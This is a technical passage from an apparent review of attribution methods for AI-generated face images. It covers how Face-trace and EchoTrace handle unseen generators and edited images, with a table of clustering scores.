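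### Other collections and edited images

To test Face-trace beyond WILD, Infantino and colleagues used images from other collections. DALL·E 3 was a known source, StyleGAN2 already had a group, and AttGAN and Latent Diffusion were new. The system attributed most of the DALL·E 3 images correctly and rejected 45.33 percent of those from the other three generators.

The system grouped those rejected images poorly. With the minimum group size lowered to 200, it accepted two new groups, but their purity was 78.94 percent and their ARI 0.33, because AttGAN's images contaminated the Latent Diffusion group. It placed 99.25 percent of the rejected images from unseen generators in a group, but only 39.19 percent of those were in the right one. About half had matched an existing group on arrival, so radii that were strict within WILD did little to keep out images from outside it.

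Editing the images was just as damaging. WILD includes copies of its images with one to three random alterations, such as compression, cropping or blur. Infantino and colleagues skipped the rejection step and clustered the copies from the ten unseen generators.

| Alterations | Clusters found | ARI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.87 | 89.19% |
| One | 14 | 0.40 | 47.16% |
| Two | 10 | 0.28 | 42.20% |
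| Three | 9 | 0.15 | 28.83% |

After three alterations the system found as many clusters as before, so a user could not detect the failure from the number of clusters. The descriptions probably cause much of the failure. When Giusti and colleagues tested the descriptions alone, the ARI fell below 0.05 after two alterations. Alterations also make rejection worse because they raise the energy of images from known generators, and the threshold still caught only about half of the altered images from unseen ones.

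Chen and colleagues handle processing better by judging sets of images and adjusting for the processing. They keep only the directions in which known generators differ, average the embeddings of eight images from one source, and subtract the average of other generated images with the same processing. Their best score had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and averaged 0.89 over ten kinds of processing, while averaged energy fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The method needs several images known to share a source, which a single upload does not provide. Images grouped in Face-trace's buffer probably share a source, so comparing the group's average with the known sources before accepting it as a new source could catch edited images from a known generator.

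An investigator with a seized collection may have no known sources, so EchoTrace, by Giusti and colleagues, uses neither labels nor a rejection threshold. It compresses each face with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, predicts each position in the compressed version from its surroundings, and uses the prediction errors as the generator's trace. It then adapts its embedding to the collection by pulling together images that are each other's nearest neighbours, and later whole groups that keep recurring.

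On sets of 100 images from Face-trace's ten unseen generators, EchoTrace estimated 9.7 sources on average. Its ARI was 0.59, about twice that of the descriptions alone. Face-trace's ARI of 0.81 is not directly comparable, because it comes from thousands of images and leaves out the noise files. EchoTrace merged the three StyleGAN versions into one cluster. When a set contained two sources, it estimated about four. Its ARI fell to 0.23 after three alterations.

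EchoTrace also has difficulty with new generators, because it must first adapt to unlabelled images from the generators it will sort. When Giusti and colleagues left three generators out of that adaptation, only about a quarter of the images from those three formed clusters of their own. The rest ended up in other generators' clusters or in mixed ones.
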